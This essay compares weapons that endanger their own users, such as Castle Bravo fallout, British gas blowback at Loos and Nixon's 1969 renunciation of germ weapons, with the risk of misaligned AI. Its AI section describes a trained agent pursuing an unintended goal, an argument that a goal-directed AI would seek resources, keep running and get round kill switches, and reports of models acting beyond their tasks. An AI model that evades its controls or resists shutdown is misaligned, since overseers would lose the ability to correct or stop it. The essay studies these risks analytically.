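# Weapons That Endanger Their Own Users as Precedents for Misaligned AI

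## How a weapon can endanger the side that holds it

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT), though its designers had predicted 6 to 7. Radioactive dust fell over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen working on the tests and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

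A self-endangering weapon is one whose possession, testing or use carries a serious risk of harm to the side that holds it. All weapons carry some risk to their users, since rifles jam and shells fall short, but the term covers only those dangerous enough that a government has reason to weigh the risk before building, testing or using them. Poison gas, disease germs and nuclear warheads are the usual examples. Governments have sometimes held back from such weapons and sometimes not. Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think that an advanced system could also be dangerous to its own makers. If they are right, it is worth knowing how governments and armies have handled weapons that could hurt them.

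### The ways it can go wrong

An attacker chooses when and where to release poison gas, but the wind then carries it and may change direction. The danger to the attacker's own troops depends on the weather, how close they stand to the release, and how long the gas stays on ground they mean to cross. Radioactive dust drifts in the same way, but higher and much further.

Germs can do something that gas cannot, which is to multiply. The quantity of gas in the shells sets a limit to the harm, and the cloud thins by the hour. A contagious disease has no such limit. A few cases can start an outbreak, and the infection can come home months later with a prisoner or a returning soldier. (Some biological weapons hardly pass from person to person, anthrax among them, and with those the main worry is drift again.)

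A weapon can also go off when nobody in authority wants it to, because a bomber crashes with a warhead on board, a circuit shorts, or an officer fires without orders. In peacetime the weapon usually sits on its owner's territory, so an accident does its damage there. Locks and safety devices help, but each one might also stop the weapon from working when the order to use it comes.

Sometimes the designers get the physics wrong. Most of Bravo's fuel was lithium-7, a common form of lithium. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains that neutrons from the explosion turned it into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically, which gave the bomb a large supply of fuel that the scientists had not planned on. Careful handling does not protect against this sort of mistake, because the error is in the calculation, and people may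 discover it only in the first full-scale trial.

Some governments have considered systems that retaliate automatically, so that an enemy cannot avoid retaliation by killing the leadership first. Such a system will also fire on a false signal, because it removes the person who might have noticed that the radar was wrong. The enemy then strikes back at the system's owner for an attack that nobody decided to launch.

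Other effects are too large to stay on one side of a border. If enough smoke from burning cities rose high into the atmosphere, it might dim the sunlight over the whole planet, including the country whose missiles started the fires.

Finally, a weapon can injure its holder's own people even if it is never used in war, because it has to be tested. The tests can harm soldiers who stand near the explosion and families who live downwind.

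One event can involve several of these mechanisms, which makes it harder to tell which of them did the harm. Bravo combined misjudged physics, drift and a test, and the physics usually gets the blame. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Department, argue that the choice of site mattered more. They compare Bravo with Union, a 7-megaton shot in the same series, whose cloud rose to 94,000 feet and spread to 45 miles across within ten minutes. Bravo's cloud was not greatly different, so the inhabited atolls would have received fallout even if Bravo had exploded with the force its designers expected. But Bravo went off over a coral reef and lifted the reef into the cloud as coarse particles, which fall back to earth quickly, while Union went off on a barge in deep water. A different site might therefore have reduced the islanders' dose.

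### Blowback, retaliation and shared harm

When people call a weapon too dangerous to use, they may mean any of three things.

Blowback is harm to the user from the weapon's own effects, as when the wind carries gas back to the side that released it or a warhead explodes in its owner's hangar.

A weapon can endanger its user by provoking the enemy to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence depends on this danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the principle of mutual assured destruction, under which any use of nuclear weapons would provoke a response in kind. Even if the attacker's bombs work perfectly and hurt only the enemy, the attacker still has to fear the enemy's bombs.

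Shared harm falls on every side, whichever of them caused it. Smoke that dims the sun everywhere is the standard case.

Two thought experiments help to separate retaliation, blowback and shared harm. In the first, the enemy has lost all means of striking back, which removes the danger of retaliation but leaves blowback and shared harm. In the second, the state gives up the weapon and a rival does not.

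| | Source of the harm | If the state holds back | If a rival goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blowback | The weapon's own effects on its user | The state avoids it | The rival bears it |
| Retaliation | The enemy's reply | The state gives the enemy nothing to reply to | The rival risks a reply |
| Shared harm | Effects that reach every side | The state does not cause it | The state suffers it with everyone else |

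A government that fears blowback can prevent it alone by leaving the weapon in storage. This requires no treaty, inspectors or trust in the enemy. The government does lose whatever advantage the weapon offered, and the enemy might still attack with a similar one.

Holding back protects a state much less from a disaster that would strike everyone than from one that would strike only the state that caused it. As an invented example, suppose each state that goes ahead with a technology has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster would strike only the state that caused it, a state that holds back cuts its risk from 10% to zero. If it would strike everyone and two states are going ahead, one that holds back cuts its risk from 19% to 10%. With ten states, the risk falls only from about 65% to about 61%, which may not seem worth giving up the technology. A government could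 then conclude that it might as well have the benefits of being first. But it could also seek an agreement that binds everyone or threaten the rivals who go on, and the size of the danger doesn't determine which it will choose.

Self-deterrence occurs when a state holds back from an attack because the effects would harm it even if nobody retaliated. Blowback and shared harm can both cause this restraint. Fear of retaliation is excluded by definition, and a good deal of confusion about why particular weapons went unused comes from mistaking one of these fears for another.

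### Misalignment and loss of control

AI is software that does tasks that would otherwise require people to think. Developers train it rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. During training, the program attempts a task many times, and an automatic procedure adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Developers can observe the resulting behaviour, but they cannot fully predict or control it in advance.

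The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review of the evidence, gives a simple example in which researchers trained an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself) to collect a coin in a game. During training the coin always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent still found its way through the level competently, but it ignored the coin and went to the old place. Fetching the coin and going to that spot had earned the same score in training, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which of the two the agent had learned.

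An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they really want. A "goal" here is the outcome towards which the system's behaviour tends, whether or not the system is conscious or has feelings or wishes.

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer correct it or shut it down. The coin agent was misaligned, but nobody had lost control of it, because the researchers could close the program and train it again with the coin in different places. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable, but that a system that does not might still be controllable with enough safety measures.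 People could also lose control of a system with no unintended goals because of an ordinary malfunction.

There is no agreed definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared definitions in reports and draft laws and found that they differ even on whether people could later regain control. They also found that in aviation the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, in nuclear power that there is a runaway chain reaction, and in defence that an adversary has taken over a weapon. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control much more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it through mere disruption, without any machine gaining it. This may better describe what people ultimately care about, but a narrower definition is more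 useful for a comparison with weapons, because the question about a weapon is whether its holder can still stop it.

At first sight this danger is unlike all the others, because an AI system that acts on goals could find a way round its safeguards, whereas a gas cannot adapt to get past a mask. Uuk and colleagues set out the usual argument that, whatever a system's objective is, it will generally do better at it if it keeps running, has more resources and meets less interference. A sufficiently goal-directed system would therefore tend towards all three, even if nobody had built any hostility into it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that traditional weapons have kill switches or human oversight, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI might recognise any control as an obstacle to its objectives and get round it.

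Some of the dangers of misaligned AI have precedents in older weapons. Nobody can switch off a gas cloud or an epidemic once it is out. Germs also respond to countermeasures, though blindly, by evolving resistance to drugs. War elephants and hired soldiers could turn on the army that brought them. A system that plans against its holder's precautions would be new among machines, but perhaps not among weapons, if hired soldiers count as weapons.

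Where misaligned AI belongs in the table depends on how far the damage spreads. A misaligned system that wrecks only its developer's own computers would be a case of blowback. But Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority "jeopardizes the security of all states". That would be a shared harm, which a cautious state could suffer because of a reckless rival.

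Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* consider a severe loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence from systems up to mid-2025 as "weakly plausible". Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports more recent disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI that their models had acted beyond their tasks.

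### Four questions for every case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons and found that they often rest on the size of the possible harm. The size of the harm alone is little help in predicting how decision-makers will behave. When a weapon was dangerous to its owner and went unused, the danger was not necessarily the reason, though it is easy to assume so. Four questions help guard against that assumption.

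1. Did the decision-makers know of the danger?
2. Did it change the decision?
3. What else explains the decision?
4. What did rivals do?

Bravo shows why each of these questions needs asking. On 31 March 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb programme, told the press that the wind had not followed the predictions. If that were true, nobody could have foreseen the danger. But the task force's own leaders wrote on 12 April that the forecast had been "essentially correct", with an error of about 10 degrees at the heights that mattered, well within the normal range. The yield was not a complete surprise either. Kunkle and Ristvet cite a radio message of 18 February, eleven days before the test, in which the designers gave 15 megatons as an upper limit that they did not expect but that safety planning should allow for. That message is better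 evidence than an official's explanation afterwards because it was written before the test. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, so he might be suspected of defending its designers, but this finding hardly flatters them.

Knowing the danger changed some of the task force's decisions but not others. It based its plans for protecting personnel on the maximum yield, and it fired four of the six shots in the series from barges, partly to reduce the fallout. But it kept Bravo on the reef because the scientists wanted extensive measurements, which required instruments on land.

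The barges were also meant to avoid destroying islands needlessly. The planners considered dropping bombs from aircraft, which would have cut the fallout dramatically, but they doubted that they would get good measurements. They also disliked the idea of a bomber taking off near Honolulu with an experimental device that lacked the safety features of a finished weapon. One danger to the Americans' own people was therefore a reason to reject a measure that would have reduced another. Motives are mixed like this in most of the cases, including the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons. A historian who looks only for fear of the weapon will usually find it, but may miss the other motives.

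According to Brookings, the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb in October 1961. Its yield was more than three times that of Bravo. In 1963, nine years after Bravo, the Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts the public outcry over Bravo among the things that led to the treaty. The danger helped end American and Soviet tests in the open air, but it took an agreement that bound both governments.

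## Poison gas: wind, retaliation and restraint in the Second World War

Within months of the first big gas attack, armies learned that gas could blow back on the troops who released it. German troops released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915. The British condemned the attack, but in September they released chlorine themselves at Loos in northern France.

### Loos

*Poison Gases in Trench Warfare* (1917) describes the usual method of releasing gas. Troops brought it to the front as a liquid in tanks and let it out through a valve. If the ground sloped slightly towards the enemy and the wind blew the same way, the gas, which is heavier than air, flowed along the ground and filled the hollows like water. The attackers had no other way to aim it, and in a weak wind the cloud stayed where it was.

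The British accepted the risk of blowback because they were short of artillery. Derek Patrick of the University of St Andrews writes that Sir Douglas Haig, whose First Army made the attack, thought he had too little artillery support and used gas to compensate. The engineers opened the cylinders at about 5.50 on the morning of 25 September.

The wind was favourable in the south of the line, and two divisions made good progress there. At the northern end, according to Forces War Records, the officer responsible for the gas declined to release it until ordered to, and the wind then pushed the chlorine back over the British troops. Elsewhere the cloud hung between the trenches, so thick that one officer could see no more than ten yards.

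Even the 15th Division, which did well, suffered from its own gas. The diary of one of its brigades, quoted by the National Archives, records "misgivings" about whether the wind was strong enough. Many men in one of that brigade's battalions, the 12th Highland Light Infantry, fell ill before leaving their trenches. A captain in the battalion reported that two or three cylinders had burst and several more had leaked. Rain had washed the protective chemicals out of the men's gas helmets and into their eyes, and many who found it hard to breathe took the helmets off.

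The National Army Museum's *Battle of Loos* counts around 2,600 British casualties from the failed gas attack, very few of them fatal. A popular reference page, *World War I Battle Of Loos*, puts the deaths at seven. The British suffered over 50,000 casualties in the whole battle, so their own gas caused about one in twenty of them and hardly any of the deaths.

Some of the officers at Loos clearly knew of the danger, but the attack went ahead anyway. Despite the result, the British Army went on to use gas extensively. When Sir John French lost his post as commander-in-chief over the failures at Loos, Haig succeeded him.

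### Why armies still disliked gas

Gas shells removed much of the danger to the side using them. Gunners could fire them over their own infantry to release gas among the enemy, perhaps miles away. The wind still mattered, but a change in its direction was much less likely to bring the gas back to the people who had fired it.

Mustard gas posed a different problem because it can contaminate ground for days. It is an oily liquid that blisters the skin and lungs, so an army that shells a village with it may not want to march through that village the next day. John Pancake, a reader who had attended an American naval school of chemical warfare, made this point in a letter in American Heritage's *Poison Gas*. He wrote that troops in the First World War often met pockets of gas days after a bombardment.

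Many soldiers objected to gas for other reasons. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) describes British Army officers who resented the interference of civilian chemists and the special privileges of the companies that handled gas. The army was a loose collection of traditional regiments that looked down on technical officers, and gas was a technical weapon. German commanders wanted to move fast and encircle the enemy. They thought gas would add to the load on crowded supply lines and produce casualties who did not die easily and needed intensive care.

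Poison gas, machine guns, tanks, aircraft and submarines all first appeared on a large scale in the First World War. The others quickly became standard equipment, but armies used gas in only a few of the roughly 200 wars between 1918 and 1990 (Meselson, *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, 1990).

### Three limits, of which one held

Britain and Germany prepared for gas warfare in 1939, and most governments expected someone to use gas. Legro compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Governments had condemned all three between the wars, and Britain and Germany both wanted to keep the limits on them when the fighting began.

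| | Limit in 1939 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines against merchant ships | Treaty rules, reaffirmed in 1936, that required attackers to provide for the safety of crews and passengers | Germany was largely ignoring the rules against Britain by October 1939, and Britain followed in spring 1940 |
| Bombing of civilians | An understanding between Britain and Germany, without a treaty | Britain approved a bombing offensive in May 1940, and bombing of the capitals followed in August |
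| Poison gas | The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned first use, and pledges that the two governments exchanged | Neither side used gas against the other |

Many of the reasons a government might not want to start a gas war also apply to using submarines and bombers, so a good explanation has to account for why governments showed more restraint with gas.

### Fear of retaliation

The usual explanation for this restraint is that each side feared the other's gas. *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (Moon, 1984) is about the experience of the Second World War, much of which supports a deterrence argument.

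The choice of victims is probably the best evidence that fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used it in China, and neither victim could retaliate on a similar scale. Neither Italy nor Japan used it against Britain or the United States, which had large stocks. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that if Germany gassed Soviet troops, the Allies would gas the Germans. The historian Richard Overy, reviewing Marion Girard Dorsey's *Holding Their Breath* in EuropeNow, adds that in 1943–44 the Royal Air Force (RAF) expanded its stock of gas bombs and drew up a list of German cities to attack if Germany used gas first.

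Germany also seems to have acted out of fear late in the war. As the country collapsed in early 1945, its army gave gas stocks priority on scarce transport so that the Allies would not find a pretext for using gas. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, accepts that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. But he also gives reasons unrelated to fear: many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began, conventional attacks were succeeding, and raw materials ran short.

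Deterrence should have prevented the bombing of cities too, but both sides bombed them even though they could expect the enemy to bomb back. Overy calls this a paradox and thinks historians have not explained why people feared gas so much more. A defender of deterrence might answer that the RAF thought retaliation was worth enduring because it expected bombing to win the war, while nobody expected as much from gas. That seems plausible, but it means the restraint came partly from a low opinion of gas.

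Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia is evidence against the treaty's power to restrain governments, but it is consistent with deterrence, because Italy had no retaliation to fear. Japan's use of gas in China is harder for deterrence to explain. From December 1941 China had allies with plenty of gas, yet British officials were still receiving convincing reports of Japanese gas attacks in 1942. The Allied stockpiles did not protect the Chinese, though they may have protected Allied troops.

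### The norm against gas

Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *Norms and Deterrence*, think that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain the restraint, because it does not explain why statesmen dreaded gas more than fire bombs. They argue that people had come to see gas as a different kind of weapon, which no civilised state should use against another, and they trace this view to a series of chance events.

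In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such shell existed, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban was unimportant. After the First World War the chemical industry and the gas-warfare lobby in Britain and the United States exaggerated the horrors of future gas attacks. They hoped to secure tariffs and save the chemical warfare departments, but their claims also strengthened the case for a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22 a committee of experts recommended that governments treat gas like any other weapon. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

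Price and Tannenwald argue that the norm against gas helped cause the armies' lack of readiness to use it in the Second World War, though historians often treat that lack of readiness as a separate reason for restraint. In their view, legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon that officers trained with and planned around.

Price and Tannenwald's best case is the American war against Japan, in which they say the United States faced no threat of retaliation. This is a little too strong for the early part of the war, when the British thought Japan might use gas in India, but by 1945 Japan had little to threaten Americans with. American Heritage puts the American stockpile at 146,000 tons, twenty times Japan's. Gas would have been enormously effective against the Japanese soldiers holding out in caves and tunnels, whom American troops were already killing with flame-throwers.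 The United States had also not ratified the Geneva Protocol, though President Roosevelt said he respected its spirit and would use gas only in retaliation.

It is less clear how long American restraint would have lasted. After heavy losses at Tarawa, a Pacific atoll, two American newspapers ran an editorial saying that the troops should have used gas there. Time's *U.S. At War* reported that sensitive readers shuddered. But Hoosier Scientist's *Whys and Hows of Chemical Warfare in WWII* quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who wrote that the bloody struggle "was eroding American repugnance to gas". By 1945 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and General Douglas MacArthur wanted to use gas. Japan surrendered before the planned invasion, so the norm may have held partly because the war ended in time. Overy suspects that Britain and the United States would have defied world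 opinion if they had thought it necessary.

Submarines also had a treaty and a bad name, yet Germany was largely disregarding the treaty within two months of the war's start. If the norm against gas was stronger, there should be evidence of this from before 1939. Otherwise the argument is circular, because it infers the norm's strength from the very non-use it is meant to explain. Price and Tannenwald show that gas had an odd and separate legal history, but it is less clear that they show a stronger prohibition.

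### What happened after accidents

Legro looks for the difference in each armed service's "organisational culture", its settled beliefs about the right way to fight. He expects a service to keep to a limit on a weapon it dislikes, even under provocation, and to find reasons to escape a limit on a weapon it believes in. Accidents are a good test of this, because each one gives a service an excuse to abandon the limit.

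On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. Hitler had ordered restraint because he hoped to avoid conflict with Britain and America. The captain said he had mistaken the ship for an armed cruiser zigzagging without lights, but the *Athenia* had its lights on and was not zigzagging, and the evening was clear. Legro attributes the sinking to German submarine training, which taught captains to attack trade aggressively but did little to teach them to tell targets apart. In December the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen*, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rules required. A German aircraft then chased the submarine off. The Royal Navy thought of submarines mainly as scouts and occasional attackers of warships.

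In May 1940 British aircraft bombed the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident. Germany did not retaliate, and its air force went on supporting the army in France. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 British bombers set off for Berlin. Legro thinks Churchill may well have known the London raid was a mistake. The RAF had believed in bombing the enemy's homeland since the First World War and had been pressing for permission to do it. Historians still argue about Churchill's own reasons.

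When the accident involved gas, both sides did their best to ignore it.

During the German invasion of Poland in September 1939, Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge at Jaslo, injuring or killing several German soldiers. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. This was correct, though Legro thinks the Germans were hoping rather than analysing. The Foreign Ministry wanted to use the incident for propaganda, but General Halder, the army's chief of staff, blocked the plan. In 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors conceded that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb, but did not pursue the matter.

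The British were just as reluctant to acknowledge Japan's use of gas in China. When reports of it arrived in 1942, the army thought it best to ignore them, because a British response might lead Japan to use gas in India. Legro concedes that this was fear of retaliation. But in 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the British chiefs of staff still would not accept the evidence. Legro takes this as a sign that they simply did not want a gas war. Their refusal is good evidence for his view but not conclusive, since they still had to consider what Germany might do to British cities.

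The worst accident happened at Bari, a port in southern Italy, in December 1943. German bombers hit an American supply ship, the *John Harvey*, which was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany began a gas war. Mustard gas spread through the harbour, where many sailors were in the water, and clouds of it drifted over the town. Legro puts the dead at some 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers. Estimates vary, and totals for the raid include people killed by the bombing rather than the gas. Secrecy probably made the gas deaths harder to count, because censors allowed medical reports to describe the injuries only in general terms.

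The Allies could have blamed Germany for the deaths and used them as Churchill had used the raid on London, but they hid the cause. When they saw that the secret would come out, they prepared a statement saying that they would use gas only in retaliation and that the accident was "a calculated risk". Legro reads this as restraint, but the Allies had another motive for silence. If Germany had learned of gas stocks so close to the front, it might have expected an attack and struck first.

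A similar story comes from the Anzio beachhead, where the Allies landed in January 1944 (Legro gives the year as 1943). A German shell hit a store of Allied chemical munitions, and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. The story comes from a British propaganda official's later account, so it is weaker evidence than the wartime files on Jaslo.

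Legro's theory explains better than deterrence or the norm does why the same government treated different weapons differently. But the gas incidents don't separate dislike of the weapon from fear of the enemy's reply. Halder seems to have stopped the propaganda because he was afraid of starting a gas war. The RAF is perhaps a better test. It could have dropped gas on Germany, and in 1942 Hugh Dowding, the former head of Fighter Command, wrote in a draft article that it should. The chiefs of staff made him remove the sentence. They opposed gas again in 1944, and Legro reports that the RAF did not want to give gas space in its bombers when it had explosives and incendiaries it trusted.

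### How much blowback explains

Overy mentions danger to an army's own troops as one reason the Axis might have held back, and Pancake, in his letter, considers it a main reason why all sides did. He argues that gas was practical only against places the victor did not intend to occupy. Bernstein, replying to Pancake in *Poison Gas*, allowed that such worries perhaps influenced Churchill's advisers and some American officers. But Marshall and MacArthur did not seem to share them, possibly because they planned to drop the gas from the air well before American troops attacked.

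Several decisions are hard to explain if blowback was the main reason for restraint. In 1940 Churchill considered using gas against a German landing in southern England, where British soldiers and civilians would have been close by. Blowback therefore probably didn't deter him from bombing German cities with gas, hundreds of miles from any British soldier. Germany had less to fear from contaminated ground once its armies were retreating, since the enemy would have had to cross it. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, although the wind could turn there too.

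Price and Tannenwald reject the wider claim that governments banned gas because it was useless. They accept that wind and supply problems made gas awkward to use, but point out that military staffs assessed it favourably many times. British reviewers in 1939 expected chemical troops to play a larger part in the next war than in the last.

Blowback probably did matter indirectly. A wartime article in The New Republic observed that mustard gas would have slowed the Germans themselves if they had used it on ground they meant to cross in Russia. This gave an army that relied on speed a reason to leave gas out of its plans. Officers had also come to dislike gas partly because it was awkward to use in the First World War, and an army that neglects a weapon for twenty years is less likely to use it in a crisis. Blowback may therefore explain part of the culture that Legro describes. There is much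 less sign of it in the decisions of 1939–45, where the recurring worry was enemy retaliation.

That worry also led to harm. The Allies had the bombs at Bari so that they could retaliate, and Allied servicemen and Italian civilians died because of them. In April 1945 an accident at a German chemical depot contaminated the land for twenty kilometres around. Despite these dangers, governments kept their stocks after the war, and the United States kept its chemical weapons even when it renounced biological ones in 1969.

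## The American decision of 1969 to give up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. No treaty required this, and he asked nothing of the Soviet Union in return. He gave the danger as his reason, saying in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and may produce global epidemics.

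The United States' stated reason for giving up biological weapons in 1969 was that they might harm everyone, Americans included. Nixon's advisers gave each other several other reasons in a large body of secret records, much of which is now public.

### The arsenal

The American stockpile contained germs for killing people, germs for making them ill, and plant diseases for destroying crops. The lethal germs included anthrax and tularaemia, a disease people can catch from rabbits. The quantities were mostly small. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the stocks were "in terms of pounds, not tons", according to minutes that Mauroni (2014) reprints in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. A 1970 inventory, which Wampler (2001) describes in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, included 220 pounds of anthrax.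 Wheat rust, a fungus, was an exception. Because biological agents decay in storage, the government was replacing 16 tons of it a year at a cost of $800,000.

Germs act slowly, so a soldier who breathes in anthrax can fight on for days before he falls ill. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, estimated perhaps two weeks of incubation after an enemy attack and another two weeks to retaliate. Mauroni notes that, by some estimates, the Soviet army planned to reach the French border within two weeks of starting a war.

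It was also hard to predict where the germs would go. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on defence, wrote that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. They thought an attacker could not be sure of confining the effects even to a large target area.

Living germs can drift, as gas can, but they can also mutate as they multiply, so a strain might behave differently in the field than it did in the laboratory. Some also infect wild animals. Tularaemia lives in rabbits and rodents, and ticks carry it between animals. An attack might therefore leave the disease in the local wildlife, from which it could spread to an occupying army or to civilians returning after the war.

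It is less clear how much any of this threatened people in the United States. Tularaemia, like anthrax, hardly ever passes from one person to another. The wind carries wheat rust spores from field to field, but the fungus attacks only plants. Using the existing stockpile was therefore unlikely to cause a global epidemic, although American scientists could have gone on to develop something more contagious.

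Secret American trials in the 1960s suggested that germ weapons could kill on a large scale. American forces held these trials at sea under a programme called Project 112, and some used live germs. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist whom Wampler quotes, describes other trials in Utah, where vaccinated volunteers sat among cages of animals while the wind blew Q fever, a bacterial disease, over them. Testers also dropped light bulbs full of imitation germs in the New York subway. J. H. Rothschild, a retired general who had worked on the weapons, argued in 1964 that spreading brucellosis over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe.

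### Accidents with a different weapon

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, after an aircraft sprayed nerve gas there. In July 1969 nerve gas leaked at an American depot on the Japanese island of Okinawa and exposed about two dozen people, nearly all American soldiers. The Army also planned to move old gas munitions across the country by train and dump them at sea.

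All of these were problems with chemical weapons, which Nixon decided to keep. If accidents on American territory had determined which weapon to give up, gas would have been the more obvious choice. But most people spoke of "chemical and biological warfare", or CBW, as one subject, so a scandal about gas also counted against biological weapons.

The criticism grew because American troops in Vietnam were using tear gas to drive enemy soldiers into the open and herbicides to clear cover along roads and destroy crops. The United States had still not ratified the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits germ warfare as well as gas warfare, and many governments thought it applied to tear gas too.

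Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review on 30 April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the government's policies, according to Wampler's summary of his memorandum. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed. On 28 May he issued National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), ordering a study of the threat from chemical and biological weapons, their usefulness, and the case for ratifying the Protocol. There had been no such review for more than 15 years.

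### The review

The Pentagon was slow to contribute to the study that the Secretary of Defense had requested, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, lists a series of memoranda about the delay.

The President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists, had finished its own study during the summer. It recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stockpile. DuBridge sent these findings to Kissinger on 22 October and said he agreed with them. He also wanted extensive publicity for any decision to end the programme, because he thought years of inconsistent policy had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

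Kissinger, who was running the review, also heard from Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague who had unusually direct access to him. Meselson gave him studies arguing that germ weapons were very risky and of little use. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol that Meselson circulated privately that September. His influence is difficult to judge, because Laird and the science advisers were already pressing for the same result and neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs.

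The NSC staff summarised the draft study for a meeting on 30 October. They concluded that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", and gave three reasons:

1. The weapons were relatively unreliable and uncontrollable.
2. They would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war.
3. It would take too long to detect an attack, deliver a counterattack and infect the enemy's population.

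The staff described the control problem in a top secret paper, so officials did not invent it for Nixon's speech. But it was one of three reasons, and the staff cited it to show that the weapons had little military use, without arguing that the germs would spread back to America.

The Joint Chiefs disagreed, claiming that the weapons were reliable and controllable. The final report, which went to the NSC on 10 November, stated that control was uncertain but included a footnote close to the Chiefs' view. According to the footnote, control was possible in anything "other than a strategic attack", though the agents needed large safety zones. The exception for strategic attacks was a large one, because the NSC staff regarded lethal germs mainly as strategic weapons, for use against whole populations.

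Supporters of keeping the weapons cited deterrence and low cost. They argued that an enemy might be more willing to use germs if the United States had none, and that starting again from nothing would take two or three years. The NSC staff replied that the United States might not detect a germ attack or know who was responsible, in which case it could hardly retaliate in kind.

Kissinger's staff also saw little risk in giving the weapons up. In the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, written for the October meeting, they called the weapons' effectiveness and controllability "admittedly questionable". They added that, with a research programme and a standby factory, the country could quickly produce germs for offensive use. At that stage they had in mind a renunciation that the government could reverse.

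On 17 November Kissinger recommended that Nixon limit the programme to defensive research and only enough offensive research to guard against surprise. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported this.

### The meeting of 18 November

Nixon opened the NSC meeting by calling chemical and biological warfare "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, had prepared a briefing in which he admitted that American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was very limited.

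Wheeler argued first for keeping the existing stocks and the ability to make more. He thought it would be a catastrophe if the country could not respond to an attack. He put the cost of germs and delivery systems at $7 million a year. The factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could begin production within 30 days.

DuBridge doubted that the weapons had much value for retaliation. "We don't know how it spreads", he said, and he was unsure about possible epidemics. No one else at the meeting came closer to mentioning the danger that Nixon would announce a week later, but DuBridge gave it one sentence, next to his point about the slow incubation.

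Wheeler then gave way. "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]", he said, and he asked only for a minimal defensive research programme. The Joint Chiefs had been the only serious opponents, so his concession largely settled the argument.

Laird spoke more about chemical weapons than biological ones. He believed that chemical weapons deterred the Soviet Union and that biological weapons did not deter anyone. He worried that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare as well, and he told the meeting, "We are on the verge of losing our CW capability." He had some reason for alarm. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) describes restrictions on transporting, testing and buying lethal chemical and biological agents that became law the day after the meeting.

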